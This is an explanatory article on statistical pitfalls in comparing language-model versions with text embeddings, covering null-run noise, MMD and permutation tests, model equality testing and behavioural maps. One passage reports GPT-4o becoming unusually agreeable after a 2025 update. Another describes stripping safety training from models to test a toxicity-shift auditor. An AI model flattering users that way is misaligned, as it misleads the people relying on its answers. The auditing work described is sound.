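# Statistical pitfalls in tracking AI model behaviour across versions with text embeddings

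## How a model version becomes a point in an embedding space

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, so that texts it treats as similar have vectors that are close together. Search tools use these vectors to match questions with documents. Researchers also use them to compare versions of a language model. They ask two versions the same questions, embed the answers, and take the distance between the two sets of vectors as a measure of how much the model's behaviour has changed.

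Customers often need to compare model versions, because developers replace their models frequently and customers have to switch. OpenAI lists every model as active, deprecated or shutdown, and recommends replacements for those it is retiring. When it set a retirement date for its popular chat model GPT-5.6 in November 2026, Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that fans of the model considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. Checking such a complaint requires finding out whether the answers changed, by how much, and in what direction.

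### The procedure on a small example

A "version" here means one identifiable release of a language model together with the settings used to query it. Those settings include the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and whether the model reasons before it answers.

The analyst fixes a list of m prompts, puts each one to every version r times, and passes all the answers through the same embedding model, which returns a vector of p numbers for each answer. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, write x_ijk for the vector of version i's k-th answer to prompt j. In practice p is large, and Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, used an embedding model with p = 4,096. The example here uses invented numbers for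 three successive versions, A, B and C, with four prompts, two answers to each, and p = 2 so that the arithmetic can be done by hand.

| Prompt | A: two answers | A: average | B: two answers | B: average | C: two answers | C: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7, 2), (5, 2) | (6, 2) | (6, 3), (4, 3) | (5, 3) | (9, 4), (7, 4) | (8, 4) |
| 2 | (2, 5), (2, 3) | (2, 4) | (1, 6), (1, 4) | (1, 5) | (−2, 7), (−2, 5) | (−2, 6) |
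| 3 | (4, 1), (6, 1) | (5, 1) | (3, 2), (5, 2) | (4, 2) | (6, 3), (8, 3) | (7, 3) |
| 4 | (3, 6), (3, 4) | (3, 5) | (2, 7), (2, 5) | (2, 6) | (−1, 8), (−1, 6) | (−1, 7) |

Averaging the two answers in each cell gives one vector per prompt. Some researchers then average over all the prompts, which reduces each version to a single short vector: A is at (4, 3), B at (3, 4) and C at (3, 5). Helm and colleagues instead keep the prompts separate and use the whole table of averages, m rows of p numbers, as the version's position. The choice between the two matters, although both are called version vectors.

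### Distance, cosine and angle

The Euclidean distance between two vectors is the straight-line distance between them, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. For the single averages, A and B differ by (−1, 1), so they are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, while B and C are 1 apart.

To compare tables, the analyst does the same with every row, averages the squared row distances over the m prompts, and takes the square root. (Helm and colleagues scale the result differently, which multiplies every distance by the same factor as long as the number of prompts stays fixed.) Between A and B, every row changes by (−1, 1), so the distance is again 1.41. Between B and C, the rows for prompts 1 and 3 change by (3, 1) and those for prompts 2 and 4 by (−3, 1). Each change has a squared length of 10, so the table distance is √10 ≈ 3.16. The second update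 is therefore more than twice the size of the first when measured with tables, even though it is the smaller of the two when measured with single averages.

The reversal occurs because the squared table distance equals the squared distance between the overall averages plus the variance of the shifts from prompt to prompt. For B and C, this gives 10 = 1 + 9. The sideways moves of three units cancel in the overall average but still add to the table distance. A model that became blunter on medical questions and gentler on legal ones could show the same pattern.

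Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is their dot product (multiply matching numbers and add) divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For the single averages of A and B, it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Many authors report one minus this value as the cosine distance. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models a fixed survey almost daily for about four months. They plotted the cosine distance of each answer from the average of that model's answers to the same question. Their curve for GPT-4o has a step in early October 2024, when OpenAI switched that name to a newer set of weights.

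Cosines near 1 can mislead, because many embedding models produce vectors that share a common direction. Adding (20, 20) to every vector in the example leaves the distance between A and B at 1.41 but raises their cosine from 0.96 to 0.999. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), a study of text posted by AI agents, found that the average vectors from successive runs were almost perfectly aligned and listed this shared direction as one possible reason.

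The displacement between two versions is the vector from one version's position to the other's. It is (−1, 1) from A to B and (0, 1) from B to C. The cosine between these displacements is 0.71, so the angle between the two updates is 45°. An angle of 0° would mean that the second update went in the same direction as the first, 90° an unrelated direction and 180° a reversal. But the tables give a cosine of 0.22 and an angle of 77° for the same answers, so the 45° angle does not by itself show that the second update partly continued the first.

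Joining the positions in order of release gives a trajectory. Qiao and colleagues measure both the distance between successive models and the cumulative distance from the first model in a family. In the example, the steps between the single averages are 1.41 and 1, and C is 2.24 from A, slightly less than the sum of the steps because the path bends.

Published trajectories are nearly always plotted in two dimensions, because 4,096 dimensions can't be drawn directly. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of points varies most and plots the points along them. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) takes the distances between points and places the points on a plane so that the plotted distances match the originals as closely as possible. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and searches for a two-dimensional layout that keeps neighbours together, giving less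 weight to long distances. Three points always lie in a plane, so PCA or MDS can show the distances between versions A, B and C exactly. With more versions, the plot generally distorts some distances.

### Within-version noise and the null run

If version A answers the same four prompts again, its answers will differ and its measured position will move a little, even though A has not changed. This scatter is the within-version noise. Its expected squared size, s², is the average squared distance between a measured position and the one that unlimited sampling would give. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove this noise. Cen and colleagues queried their offline models at temperature zero and still saw irregular variation from day to day, more in Gemini 1.0 Pro than in Claude 3 Haiku.

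We can estimate s² from the example. The two answers in every cell lie one unit either side of their average, so their squared deviations add up to 2. Dividing by r − 1 = 1 gives a variance of 2 for a single answer. Averaging two answers halves this to 1, which is s² for the table, where the noise is not averaged across rows. The single average pools four rows, so its s² is 0.25.

A null run compares two independent samples from the same version, so the true difference is zero. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses this check on a test that scores answers, and compares it to weighing the same object twice, where the difference should be zero. The difference between two scores can average zero because its errors fall on both sides of zero, but a distance is never negative, so its errors can't cancel in this way. If each sample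 has an expected squared error of s², the squared distance in a null run averages 2s², because the two errors are independent and their expected squares add.

Version A's own answers show the effect. The first answers to the four prompts average (4, 3.5) and the second answers average (4, 2.5). These two samples of one unchanged model lie a full unit apart, which is the distance between B and C. (With a single answer per prompt on each side, the expected squared distance is 1. With two it falls to 0.5.)

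| | Single average | Table of prompt averages |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from A to B | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Distance from B to C | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| Distance from A to C | 2.24 | 3.74 |
| Angle between the two updates | 45° | 77° |
| Typical null-run distance, √(2s²) | 0.71 | 1.41 |

Which update looks real in comparison with the last row depends on the choice of version vector. With single averages, the step from A to B is twice the null distance, and the step from B to C is less convincing. With tables, the step from A to B is no larger than the typical distance between two runs of an unchanged version, while the step from B to C is well above it. Pooling the prompts reduces noise, which helps when every prompt moves the same way, but it also cancels out movements in opposite directions.

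This comparison requires repeated answers to the same prompt. Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, sampled 25 answers to each question at every date, and *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) describes 20 or 30 runs per prompt on two unchanged models. Qiao and colleagues gave 10,000 prompts to each of 32 models but collected only one answer to each prompt per model. They acknowledge that their distances include the variability of the answers, but with one answer per prompt they cannot subtract it.

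### Three meanings of drift

The plainest kind of drift is the change from one named release to the next, as from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. Sometimes the developer announces the change. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 24 June 2026 records an update to "chat-latest", a name that points to the latest Instant model in ChatGPT. Customers can't always tell which model such a name refers to. In the forum post *Clarification needed*, one customer asked which model "gpt-5-mini" would point to once OpenAI shut down the dated release of that name. Sometimes users notice a change before anyone explains it. In April 2025, GPT-4o became unusually agreeable after a training update, which OpenAI withdrew within four days. The name never changed, and Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that anyone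 who had tested GPT-4o shortly before the update couldn't tell whether the results still applied.

Developers offer dated snapshots as fixed versions, but a snapshot's serving configuration and behaviour can both change. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names over two months and recorded the code that OpenAI returns to identify its serving configuration. The four dated names each returned between 37 and 163 different codes. A new code does not necessarily mean new behaviour, but *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a dated snapshot's answering bias halved between June and August, while a related component did not change. The description of a version should therefore include the date of the queries as well as the model name and settings.

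A model's output can also drift within one conversation, where the model stays fixed and only the text in front of it grows. For the essay *Reading the Grain*, four versions of Claude Opus wrote journals of twenty entries, with their own earlier entries supplied each time, and a measure of distancing language fell by between 20% and 57% over the course of the journals. Version comparisons concern change between releases and change behind an unchanged name, so they have to hold drift within a conversation constant. The simplest way is to open a fresh conversation for every prompt.

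### Three views of what the measurements show

Helm and colleagues, like Qiao and colleagues, treat the geometry as a map of behaviour, on which nearby models behave alike and a displacement describes a change. A more cautious view is that a shift in the embeddings signals only that something about the answers changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) similarly detects a single step of further training from the probabilities a model assigns to words, but does not describe what that step did to the model's behaviour. The third view is that researchers should define the behaviours they care about and score those directly. Kaplan does this, and so does Parikh (2026) in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, using frozen sets of prompts that anyone can rerun on each new release.

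Much of the disagreement is about whether an embedding model captures the behaviour that matters, since a safe answer and a harmful one may share most of their words. Some of it is about whether a measured shift comes from the model or from the way someone sampled and processed its answers. Angles are also open to doubt, because 45° may mean something quite different in thousands of dimensions than it does on paper. So are two-dimensional plots and trends drawn through four or five releases. The analyst's choices can also affect the result. In the example, switching between two reasonable version vectors changed which update looked larger.

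## The view that the geometry maps behaviour

Some researchers treat embedding geometry as a map on which models that are close together behave alike. If they are right, an analyst can use a new model's position to predict things nobody has measured, such as how often it produces toxic text or what it would score on a medical exam. The most developed version of the idea is the data kernel perspective space, a method that Hayden Helm, Aranyak Acharyya, Carey Priebe and several co-authors have worked out in a series of papers since 2024.

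### From answers to coordinates

The method starts from the table of prompt averages, written X_i for model i, with m prompts and r answers to each. The distance between any two of the n models is

D = ||X_i − X_i'|| / √m

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. This is the table distance from the worked example.

The √m comes from *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues, 2026). Two of the group's 2024 papers divide by m instead, which is harmless while the prompts stay fixed but not when the analyst adds more. Suppose two models' average answers never differ by more than b on any prompt. The numerator is then at most b√m, so dividing by m gives at most b/√m. This shrinks to zero as prompts are added, so all the models would converge to the same point. Dividing by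 √m gives a typical difference per prompt, which can settle at a positive value.

Multidimensional scaling then turns the distances into coordinates. The classical version squares every distance, centres the matrix by rows and columns, and multiplies by −1/2. This recovers the dot products between the points, measured from their common centre. The analyst keeps the d directions along which the points spread most. For the three versions in the example, one solution has A at (0, 0), B at (0.80, 1.16) and C at (3.74, 0). Rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole arrangement doesn't change the distances, so only the relative positions are meaningful.

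### What the theorems prove

An estimate is consistent if it approaches its target as data accumulate. Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space*, proved this for the map. The target is the arrangement that unlimited sampling would give, with each model's expected embedding on every prompt in place of its observed average. With the models and prompts fixed, the distances between estimated positions converge to the target distances as r grows. (Strictly, they do so along some subsequence of sample sizes.)

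When prompts are added too, two more conditions apply. The distances between models must approach the distances between some fixed set of points, and the variance of a single answer, averaged over the prompts and divided by r, must go to zero. This second quantity is s² for the table, the within-version noise. If the number of models also grows, their target points must lie on a smooth surface of limited extent. Acharyya and colleagues call consistency "the least we could ask for", since it doesn't show how many answers are enough.

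The later paper bounds the error at finite sample sizes. With high probability, and after the best possible rotation, the error of the whole map is at most

K × ( c·n/√(mr) + Γ/r )

Here Γ is an upper bound on the variance of a single embedded answer, c combines constants that describe how the answers are distributed, and K depends on the number of dimensions and how spread out the models are along each one. Quadrupling either the prompts or the answers per prompt halves the first term, and doubling the number of models doubles it. The second term depends only on r, because noise inflates every distance and adding prompts does not correct this. If the prompts are fixed and K stays bounded, r must grow faster than n² for the error to approach zero.

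The bound requires that the averaged answers be bounded and light-tailed, that the target arrangement have a fixed number of dimensions, and that the weakest of those dimensions be well above the noise. Tracking five releases of one model keeps n small, which helps. But releases that barely differ produce a weak dimension, and K grows as that dimension shrinks, so the guarantee is weakest when the changes are subtle.

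Acharyya and colleagues suggest using the bound to choose r in advance. This seems difficult, because the theorem proves that one of the constants exists but doesn't give its value. In their simulations, they set that constant to 0.0005. As r rose with n, the average error fell from 0.235 with five models to 0.149 with 25, and it was always below the bound. They also checked the bound on a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, again with only two prompts. For eight models, that design takes 304 answers to each prompt. The bound is much more informative about how error scales than about how many answers to collect.

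Most applications do the opposite and use many prompts with one answer each. The 2024 experiments give this some support. Extra prompts improved the map more than extra answers did, both for a Llama 3 model given different background sentences and for an image generator.

### What positions have predicted

The theorems concern sampling error. The evidence that positions describe behaviour comes from prediction. The analyst places all the models on the map and uses a known property of most of them to predict the same property for a held-out model.

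Helm and colleagues began with a toy case in which they made 550 "models" from one Llama 2 chat model by giving each its own sentence about the statistician R. A. Fisher, placed before every prompt. Half the sentences concerned his statistics and half his support for eugenics. The models' answers to 100 questions about Fisher separated the two groups on the map, and a model's nearest neighbour gave a usable prediction of how often it would say yes to a separate question, whether Fisher was great.

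They then fine-tuned 50 copies of the same chat model (trained them further on a small dataset). The training data for only half of the copies included questions about politics and government, which stood in for sensitive data. A simple linear classifier could separate the two groups by position. Ten prompts about politics worked about as well for this as 50 prompts on topics outside the training data.

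For toxicity and social bias, they used 58 models, some fine-tuned or merged from others in the set. Given enough prompts, the score of the nearest model on the map predicted a model's score better than the average of all the models did. It also beat the average of the model's known relatives, a demanding baseline. However, the prompts for the map came from the same collections as the prompts used to score toxicity and bias, so the classifier scores being predicted were for answers very similar to those used to build the map.

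The most thorough test of this kind uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with scored answers. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, took up to 95 models from the HELM-Lite leaderboard and predicted each model's full score from an eight-dimensional position. They held out whole families at a time, so no Llama model, for example, was used to predict another. They compared this method with guessing the average score of the other models and with scoring the few available answers directly. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

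| Task | Average of other models | Scoring 4 answers | Position from 4 answers | Scoring 64 answers | Position from 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reasoning | 0.093 | 0.196 | 0.068 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Medical exam | 0.131 | 0.177 | 0.097 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| Translation | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| Mathematics | 0.234 | 0.167 | 0.105 | 0.039 | 0.070 |

With four answers, the position gives better results than direct scoring on every task. With 64, it still does better on three tasks, but direct scoring is far better on mathematics. The legal and medical results are weaker evidence about text embeddings than they seem, because those tasks are multiple choice and their vectors only recorded which option a model picked. Only the translation and mathematics tasks tested a text encoder. On one mathematics subtask, the best of six embedding models gave errors about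 20% lower than the worst with a single prompt, but the gap had closed by 30 prompts.

That method needs every model to have answered the same prompts. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by comparing every answer from one model with every answer from another and giving more weight to pairs whose prompts are similar. This could help in tracking versions, because an analyst who changed the prompt set could still use saved answers from a model that its developer has shut down. On 93 models and 18 tasks, predicting from the models' positions with one answer per task gave an error of 0.137, against 0.292 for direct scoring. With eight answers per task, direct scoring had the lower error, 0.092 against 0.109. Helm and colleagues attribute this to a residual bias in the positions, which further answers do not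 remove. On a second collection, of 45 models and 16 tasks, predicting from positions still had the lower error with eight answers, 0.060 against 0.081.

### Reconstructing model families

If a model's position reflects how it behaves, related models should be close together. *PhyloLM* (2024) compares models using a standard measure of genetic distance from population genetics. It treats each model as a population, each prompt as a gene and each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as a variant of that gene.

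Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, gave 600 prompts to 305 open models and embedded the whole answers. They joined each model's vectors end to end and shortened the result with a random projection, which roughly preserves distances. To test the method, they took 83 pairs of models whose relationship is documented on Hugging Face, where most open models are published, and 83 random pairs. They trained a classifier on most of these pairs and used it to classify the rest. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a related pair above an unrelated one, was between 0.979 and 0.992 depending on the embedding model, compared with 0.788 for *PhyloLM*'s distances. A family tree built from the *LLM DNA* distances broadly followed the order of release, with Llama 2 leading to Llama 3, although the method used no dates.

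These figures are impressive, but random pairs are easy to recognise as unrelated, and the test set held only about 33 pairs. Prompts made of random English words worked just as well, with an AUC of 0.987. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but it also suggests that models from the same family resemble each other in almost anything they write. If so, recovering a family tree is weak evidence that the same map would show a change in how a model handles, say, questions about medication.

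Their fine-tuning experiment is closer to the problem of comparing versions. Training Llama 3 8B Instruct on ten mathematics examples moved it 0.69 from its starting point, and training it on 10,000 moved it only 0.80. The distance rises with more training, but very unevenly. How much of the 0.69 is due to training depends on the null distance for the untouched model.

### Maps built from probabilities

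*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (Oyama et al., 2025) maps models without using an embedding model or generating any text. Each of 1,018 models scores the same 10,000 short texts from a public corpus. A model's score for a text is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to each successive token. Its 10,000 scores form its vector. Subtracting each model's average and then each text's average gives centred coordinates, written q.

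The attraction is that distances between these vectors have a definite meaning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models is the extra length needed, on average, to encode text from one using a code designed for the other. Oyama and colleagues show that

2 × KL ≈ ||q_i − q_j||² / N

where N is the number of texts. The reason takes a few lines. Let u be the log-probability that model j gives a text minus the log-probability that model i gives it. Since j's probabilities sum to one, the average of e^u over texts drawn from i is exactly 1. If u is small, e^u is about 1 + u + u²/2, so the average of −u must be about half the average of u². The first of these is the KL divergence, and the average of u² is nearly the variance of u, which the squared distance estimates.

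The argument depends on both models being close to the source of the texts, but over whole texts they usually aren't. *Revealing Language Model Trajectories via Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) reports a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte between fine-tuned models and the models they came from, and 2.1 between random pairs. The texts average 972 bytes, so even the smaller figure implies that u typically varies by about 23, far too much for the approximation above. The case for reading the distances as divergences is therefore mostly empirical. Among 287 models that tokenize text the same way, squared distances correlated at 0.90 with a divergence estimate built up token by token.

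These maps also predict benchmark scores. Across 996 models, predicted and actual average scores on six benchmarks had a correlation of 0.976. Oyama and colleagues advise interpreting this result conservatively, because near-copies of the same model could be in both the training and test data. Helm and his co-authors avoided that problem by holding out whole model families.

An advantage of this kind of map for version tracking is that the model doesn't generate answers, so it adds no sampling noise. But the analyst needs the model's probability for every token in a chosen text, which is easy to get only with open weights. Commercial interfaces for closed models generally return a new answer, at best with probabilities for the tokens the model wrote and a few alternatives, so an outsider can't score a supplied text. The map also describes the probabilities a model assigns to existing text,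 which may not reflect how it answers users.

### Whether a position stands for behaviour

Consistency means that the estimated position approaches the position defined by the chosen prompts and encoder. It does not guarantee that this position captures the behaviour of interest. For example, an encoder could replace each answer with its length, up to some maximum. With the prompts fixed, the consistency theorem would still apply, and unlimited sampling would produce an accurate map, but only of how long each model's answers are.

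Averaging discards information as well. In the worked example, version A answers the first prompt sometimes at (7, 2) and sometimes at (5, 2). A version that always answered at (6, 2) would have the same position on that prompt, even though its answers never vary. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that their results are hard to interpret for properties that do not depend on average answers, and that they have no general bound on how much is lost when a position stands in for a model.

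The distances also depend on the prompts. Wu and colleagues computed distances between the same models from two unrelated sets of prompts, and the two sets of distances correlated at 0.78. That is high, but about 40% of the variation in either set of distances is not shared with the other.

A theorem by Helm and colleagues also links a model's position on the map to its benchmark score. They prove that, with enough reference models and enough answers, predicting a model's score from its nearest neighbour works better than scoring a few of its answers directly. One of their assumptions is that models close together on the map have similar scores, which is the point in dispute.

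The map view therefore depends on the experiments, and they support it well. A regression on the models' positions beats the average of the other models on all four HELM-Lite tasks, even for families it had never seen, and with four answers it cuts the error on mathematics by more than half. It could not do this if positions carried no information about behaviour. The encoder misses some things, but it keeps enough to be useful for some purposes.

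It is less clear how far this carries over to successive releases. Each prediction depended on other models whose toxicity or exam score someone had already measured. Without those labels, a displacement does not show whether a model has become more toxic or worse at algebra. Helm and colleagues also warn that a nearest neighbour can't predict a score higher than any in the reference set, which is a problem for a new flagship model that may outscore them all. However, they expect smaller errors when the reference set includes the new model's relatives, as it normally would in version tracking.

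The errors in the table are also for single models, whereas a customer deciding whether to switch needs the difference between two. If the predicted mathematics scores of an old and a new release are each off by 0.07, the predicted change is exactly right if both errors are in the same direction and off by 0.14 if they are in opposite directions. Neighbouring releases may well share most of their error. Predicting the change in score from the displacement, over many pairs of releases with known scores, would test this.

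## The view that embeddings can show only that something changed

A more cautious approach is to use embeddings only to detect change. The analyst tests whether two versions answer the same prompts differently, but doesn't interpret the direction in which the answers moved. This doesn't require toxicity scores or exam results from other models, and it works with a much cruder embedding model. A poor embedding model may hide a real change, but in a properly run test it can't raise the false alarm rate above the level the analyst chose.

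### Why a raw distance cannot serve as the alarm

Suppose each version answers one prompt r times. Let μ and ν be the average embeddings that unlimited sampling would give for the old and new versions, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of a single answer's embedding. The total variance of a single answer is tr(Σ), the sum of the variances of the p coordinates, so the within-version noise s² is tr(Σ)/r.

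The squared distance in a null run averages 2s². A true displacement, ν − μ, adds its own squared length, because its cross terms with the errors average zero. This gives

expected squared distance = ||ν − μ||² + 2·tr(Σ)/r

If tr(Σ) = 0.2 and the vectors have length 1, two answers to the same prompt have an average cosine of 0.8. With ten answers from each version, the second term is 2 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.04, so the mean embeddings of two samples from an unchanged model typically lie about 0.2 apart.

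| Answers per prompt | Typical distance, no change | Typical distance, true shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

In the table distance, each prompt contributes 0.04, so adding prompts leaves the average at 0.04 and reduces only the scatter around it. If the noise is roughly normal and spreads evenly over 20 directions, the squared distance has a standard deviation of 0.013 with one prompt and 0.0013 with 100. An analyst who used 10,000 prompts but forgot the bias would get a very precise estimate of a 0.2 shift (the square root of 0.04) in a model that had not changed.

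The bias also differs between versions. When two versions have different noise, the second term becomes the sum of their two traces divided by r, so a version with more varied answers looks further from every other version even if their averages are the same.

Collecting more answers per prompt reduces the bias. The analyst can also remove it by estimating tr(Σ) from the repeated answers and subtracting the noise term. In the example with versions A, B and C, the noise term is 2. Subtracting it reduces the squared table distance from 2 to 0 between A and B, and from 10 to 8 between B and C.

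### Comparing whole sets of answers

Even an unbiased distance between averages misses changes that leave the average where it was. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between whole distributions. It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two answers are, and its square is

MMD² = average similarity within the old answers + average similarity within the new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new

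If both sets come from the same distribution, an old answer is as similar to a new one as to another old one, and the three terms cancel on average. For an unbiased estimate, the analyst leaves out each answer's similarity to itself. With the dot product as the kernel, the formula gives the corrected squared distance between averages. A common alternative is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two answers and σ, the bandwidth, sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. This kernel is "characteristic", which means that the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical (*AgentProv*, 2026). *AgentProv* applies the same idea to AI agents, using a simpler kernel to compare which tools they choose.

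Take the earlier case of version A, which answers the first prompt at (7, 2) or (5, 2) equally often, and a successor that always answers at (6, 2). With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1:

- Two of the old answers are either identical, with similarity 1, or 2 apart, with similarity 0.135. The average is 0.568.
- Two of the new answers always have similarity 1.
- An old and a new answer are always 1 apart, with similarity 0.607.

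The squared MMD is 0.568 + 1 − 1.213 = 0.355, which shows the loss of variety. The result depends heavily on the bandwidth, σ. With σ = 10, all the answers look nearly alike and the squared MMD falls to 0.00007.

### The permutation test

An MMD of 0.355 still needs a standard of comparison. The permutation test gets one from the data:

1. Compute the MMD between the old and new answers.
2. Pool the answers to each prompt and forget which version wrote them.
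3. Split each pool at random into two groups of the original sizes and compute the MMD again.
4. Repeat the split many times, often 1,000 or more.
5. Report the p-value, the share of random splits that gave an MMD at least as large as the real one.

If the version has not changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and the real split is just one of many equally likely splits. A p-value below 0.05 then occurs at most 5% of the time, whatever the kernel or embedding model. Comparing the real split with random ones also accounts for the upward bias, because the random splits contain the same sampling noise. When the two samples are the same size, the p-value is the same with or without the bias correction.

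In the small example, with four answers from each version and two of the old ones at each position, there are 70 ways to split the eight answers. Of these, 14 give an MMD at least as large as the real one, so p = 0.20 and the test does not detect the change. With ten answers from each version, only 506 of the 184,756 splits match or exceed the real MMD, so p = 0.003. A permutation test on the distance between averages would give p = 1 in both cases, because the real distance is zero and no split can give a smaller one.

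*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a test that embeds the answers and reports an effect size alongside the p-value. The test assumes that distances between embeddings correspond to human judgements of similarity. Only the effect size needs this assumption, so the view that embeddings can show only that something changed does not depend on it.

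### Model equality testing

Most of the recent work on language models starts from *Model Equality Testing* by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024). They wanted to know whether companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models serve the models Meta released. A provider might quantize a model (store its weights at lower precision) to save money, or add a watermark, a bias in word choice that makes the text recognisable later.

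Gao and colleagues used MMD with kernels that work on text without an embedding model. Their "one-hot" kernel counts two answers as similar only if they are identical. An all-substrings kernel counts every sequence of tokens that two answers share. Both can in principle detect any difference, but the one-hot kernel is nearly useless for long answers, because a small sample may contain no exact duplicates. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. It needed the fewest samples, but it can miss some differences because it compares only how often each token occurs at each position.

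In simulations, five models continued 25 short Wikipedia passages, writing up to 50 tokens each time. With an average of ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking, where power is the probability of detecting a real difference. It detected 8-bit quantization every time in two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 8% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, barely above the false-alarm rate. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also reports power below 20%, and usually near 5%, for smaller quantized models.

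Two of their other results are directly relevant to successive releases. The test detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. They also compared characters instead of tokens so that the test could be used on models with different vocabularies. This version distinguished Llama 3 8B from Llama 3.1 8B 76% of the time, and models from different families every time.

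They then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a Llama model served by a particular company, and found that 11 differed from Meta's released weights. The answers they print from one of these, served by Perplexity, suggest a loss of variety like the one in the example. Asked to continue a passage about a book of film interviews, the endpoint gave the same publisher and year, 1988, in all three printed answers. The original model's three answers included two publishers and two years.

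Gao and colleagues also checked whether pairs of endpoints with a larger MMD differed more in performance. On a set of coding problems, MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between pairs. Some pairs had a large MMD but were about equally inaccurate, because one endpoint wrote faulty code and the other wrote nonsense. This supports using MMD as an alarm and being careful about treating its size as a measure of harm.

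### Testing again and again

A customer who depends on a model will want to test it regularly, but repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm above the rate for a single test. Twenty independent tests of an unchanged model, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a betting scheme that lets the analyst check for a difference after every prompt while keeping the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, on each new prompt, that the two versions will differ. If the versions don't differ, the bets are fair at best, so expected wealth never exceeds 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore stop and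 report a difference as soon as wealth reaches 20.

The bets use scores for a named behaviour, such as toxicity, and not embeddings. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier prompts which scores are more typical of the old version. The bettor's wealth is then multiplied by

(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / exp(ε)

where ε is a tolerance, zero in the strictest test. A bettor who gains 20% on every prompt passes 20 after 17 prompts. Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models in stages and tested each stage for a change in toxicity. For Llama 3, the test detected even the mildest stage nearly 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, and false alarms stayed below 5% for all three models.

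*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies repeated testing to embeddings. Its system sends 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours, embeds the answers, and compares them with a baseline using the energy distance. The energy distance is twice the average distance between old and new answers, minus the average distances within the old set and within the new set. In the example it is 2 × 1 − 1 − 0 = 1, so the energy distance also detects the loss of variety. A permutation test gives a p-value for each comparison, and a method related to the betting scheme accumulates the evidence across comparisons.

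In controlled trials, the system detected a new model family, a new version, quantization and new serving software at the first check after each change. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In November 2025 it monitored several companies serving the same model, Kimi K2. It detected no changes at Moonshot, the model's developer, but raised an alarm at nearly every check of another company, DeepInfra. Alarms this frequent give a customer little to act on. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that serving conditions can make an endpoint persistently unstable.

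Cheaper methods don't use embeddings. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, a tiny change in the weights can abruptly change the answers to these prompts. Using five such prompts and collecting three answers to each per day, they found lasting changes in 8 of 53 endpoints over 23 days. A provider's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, the replacement of one Mistral model with an entirely different one.

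If the analyst only wants to detect that something changed, other methods are strong alternatives to embeddings. Embeddings have the advantage of covering the whole answer, and the saved vectors can later help to describe the change.

### Detectors based on shape

Some researchers look for changes in the shape of the cloud of embeddings. Persistent homology captures this shape by connecting every pair of points closer than some threshold and gradually raising the threshold. As it rises, separate clusters merge, and loops appear and fill in. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) describes a "barcode" that records the thresholds at which each cluster or loop appears and disappears. Comparing barcodes from two periods gives a measure of drift.

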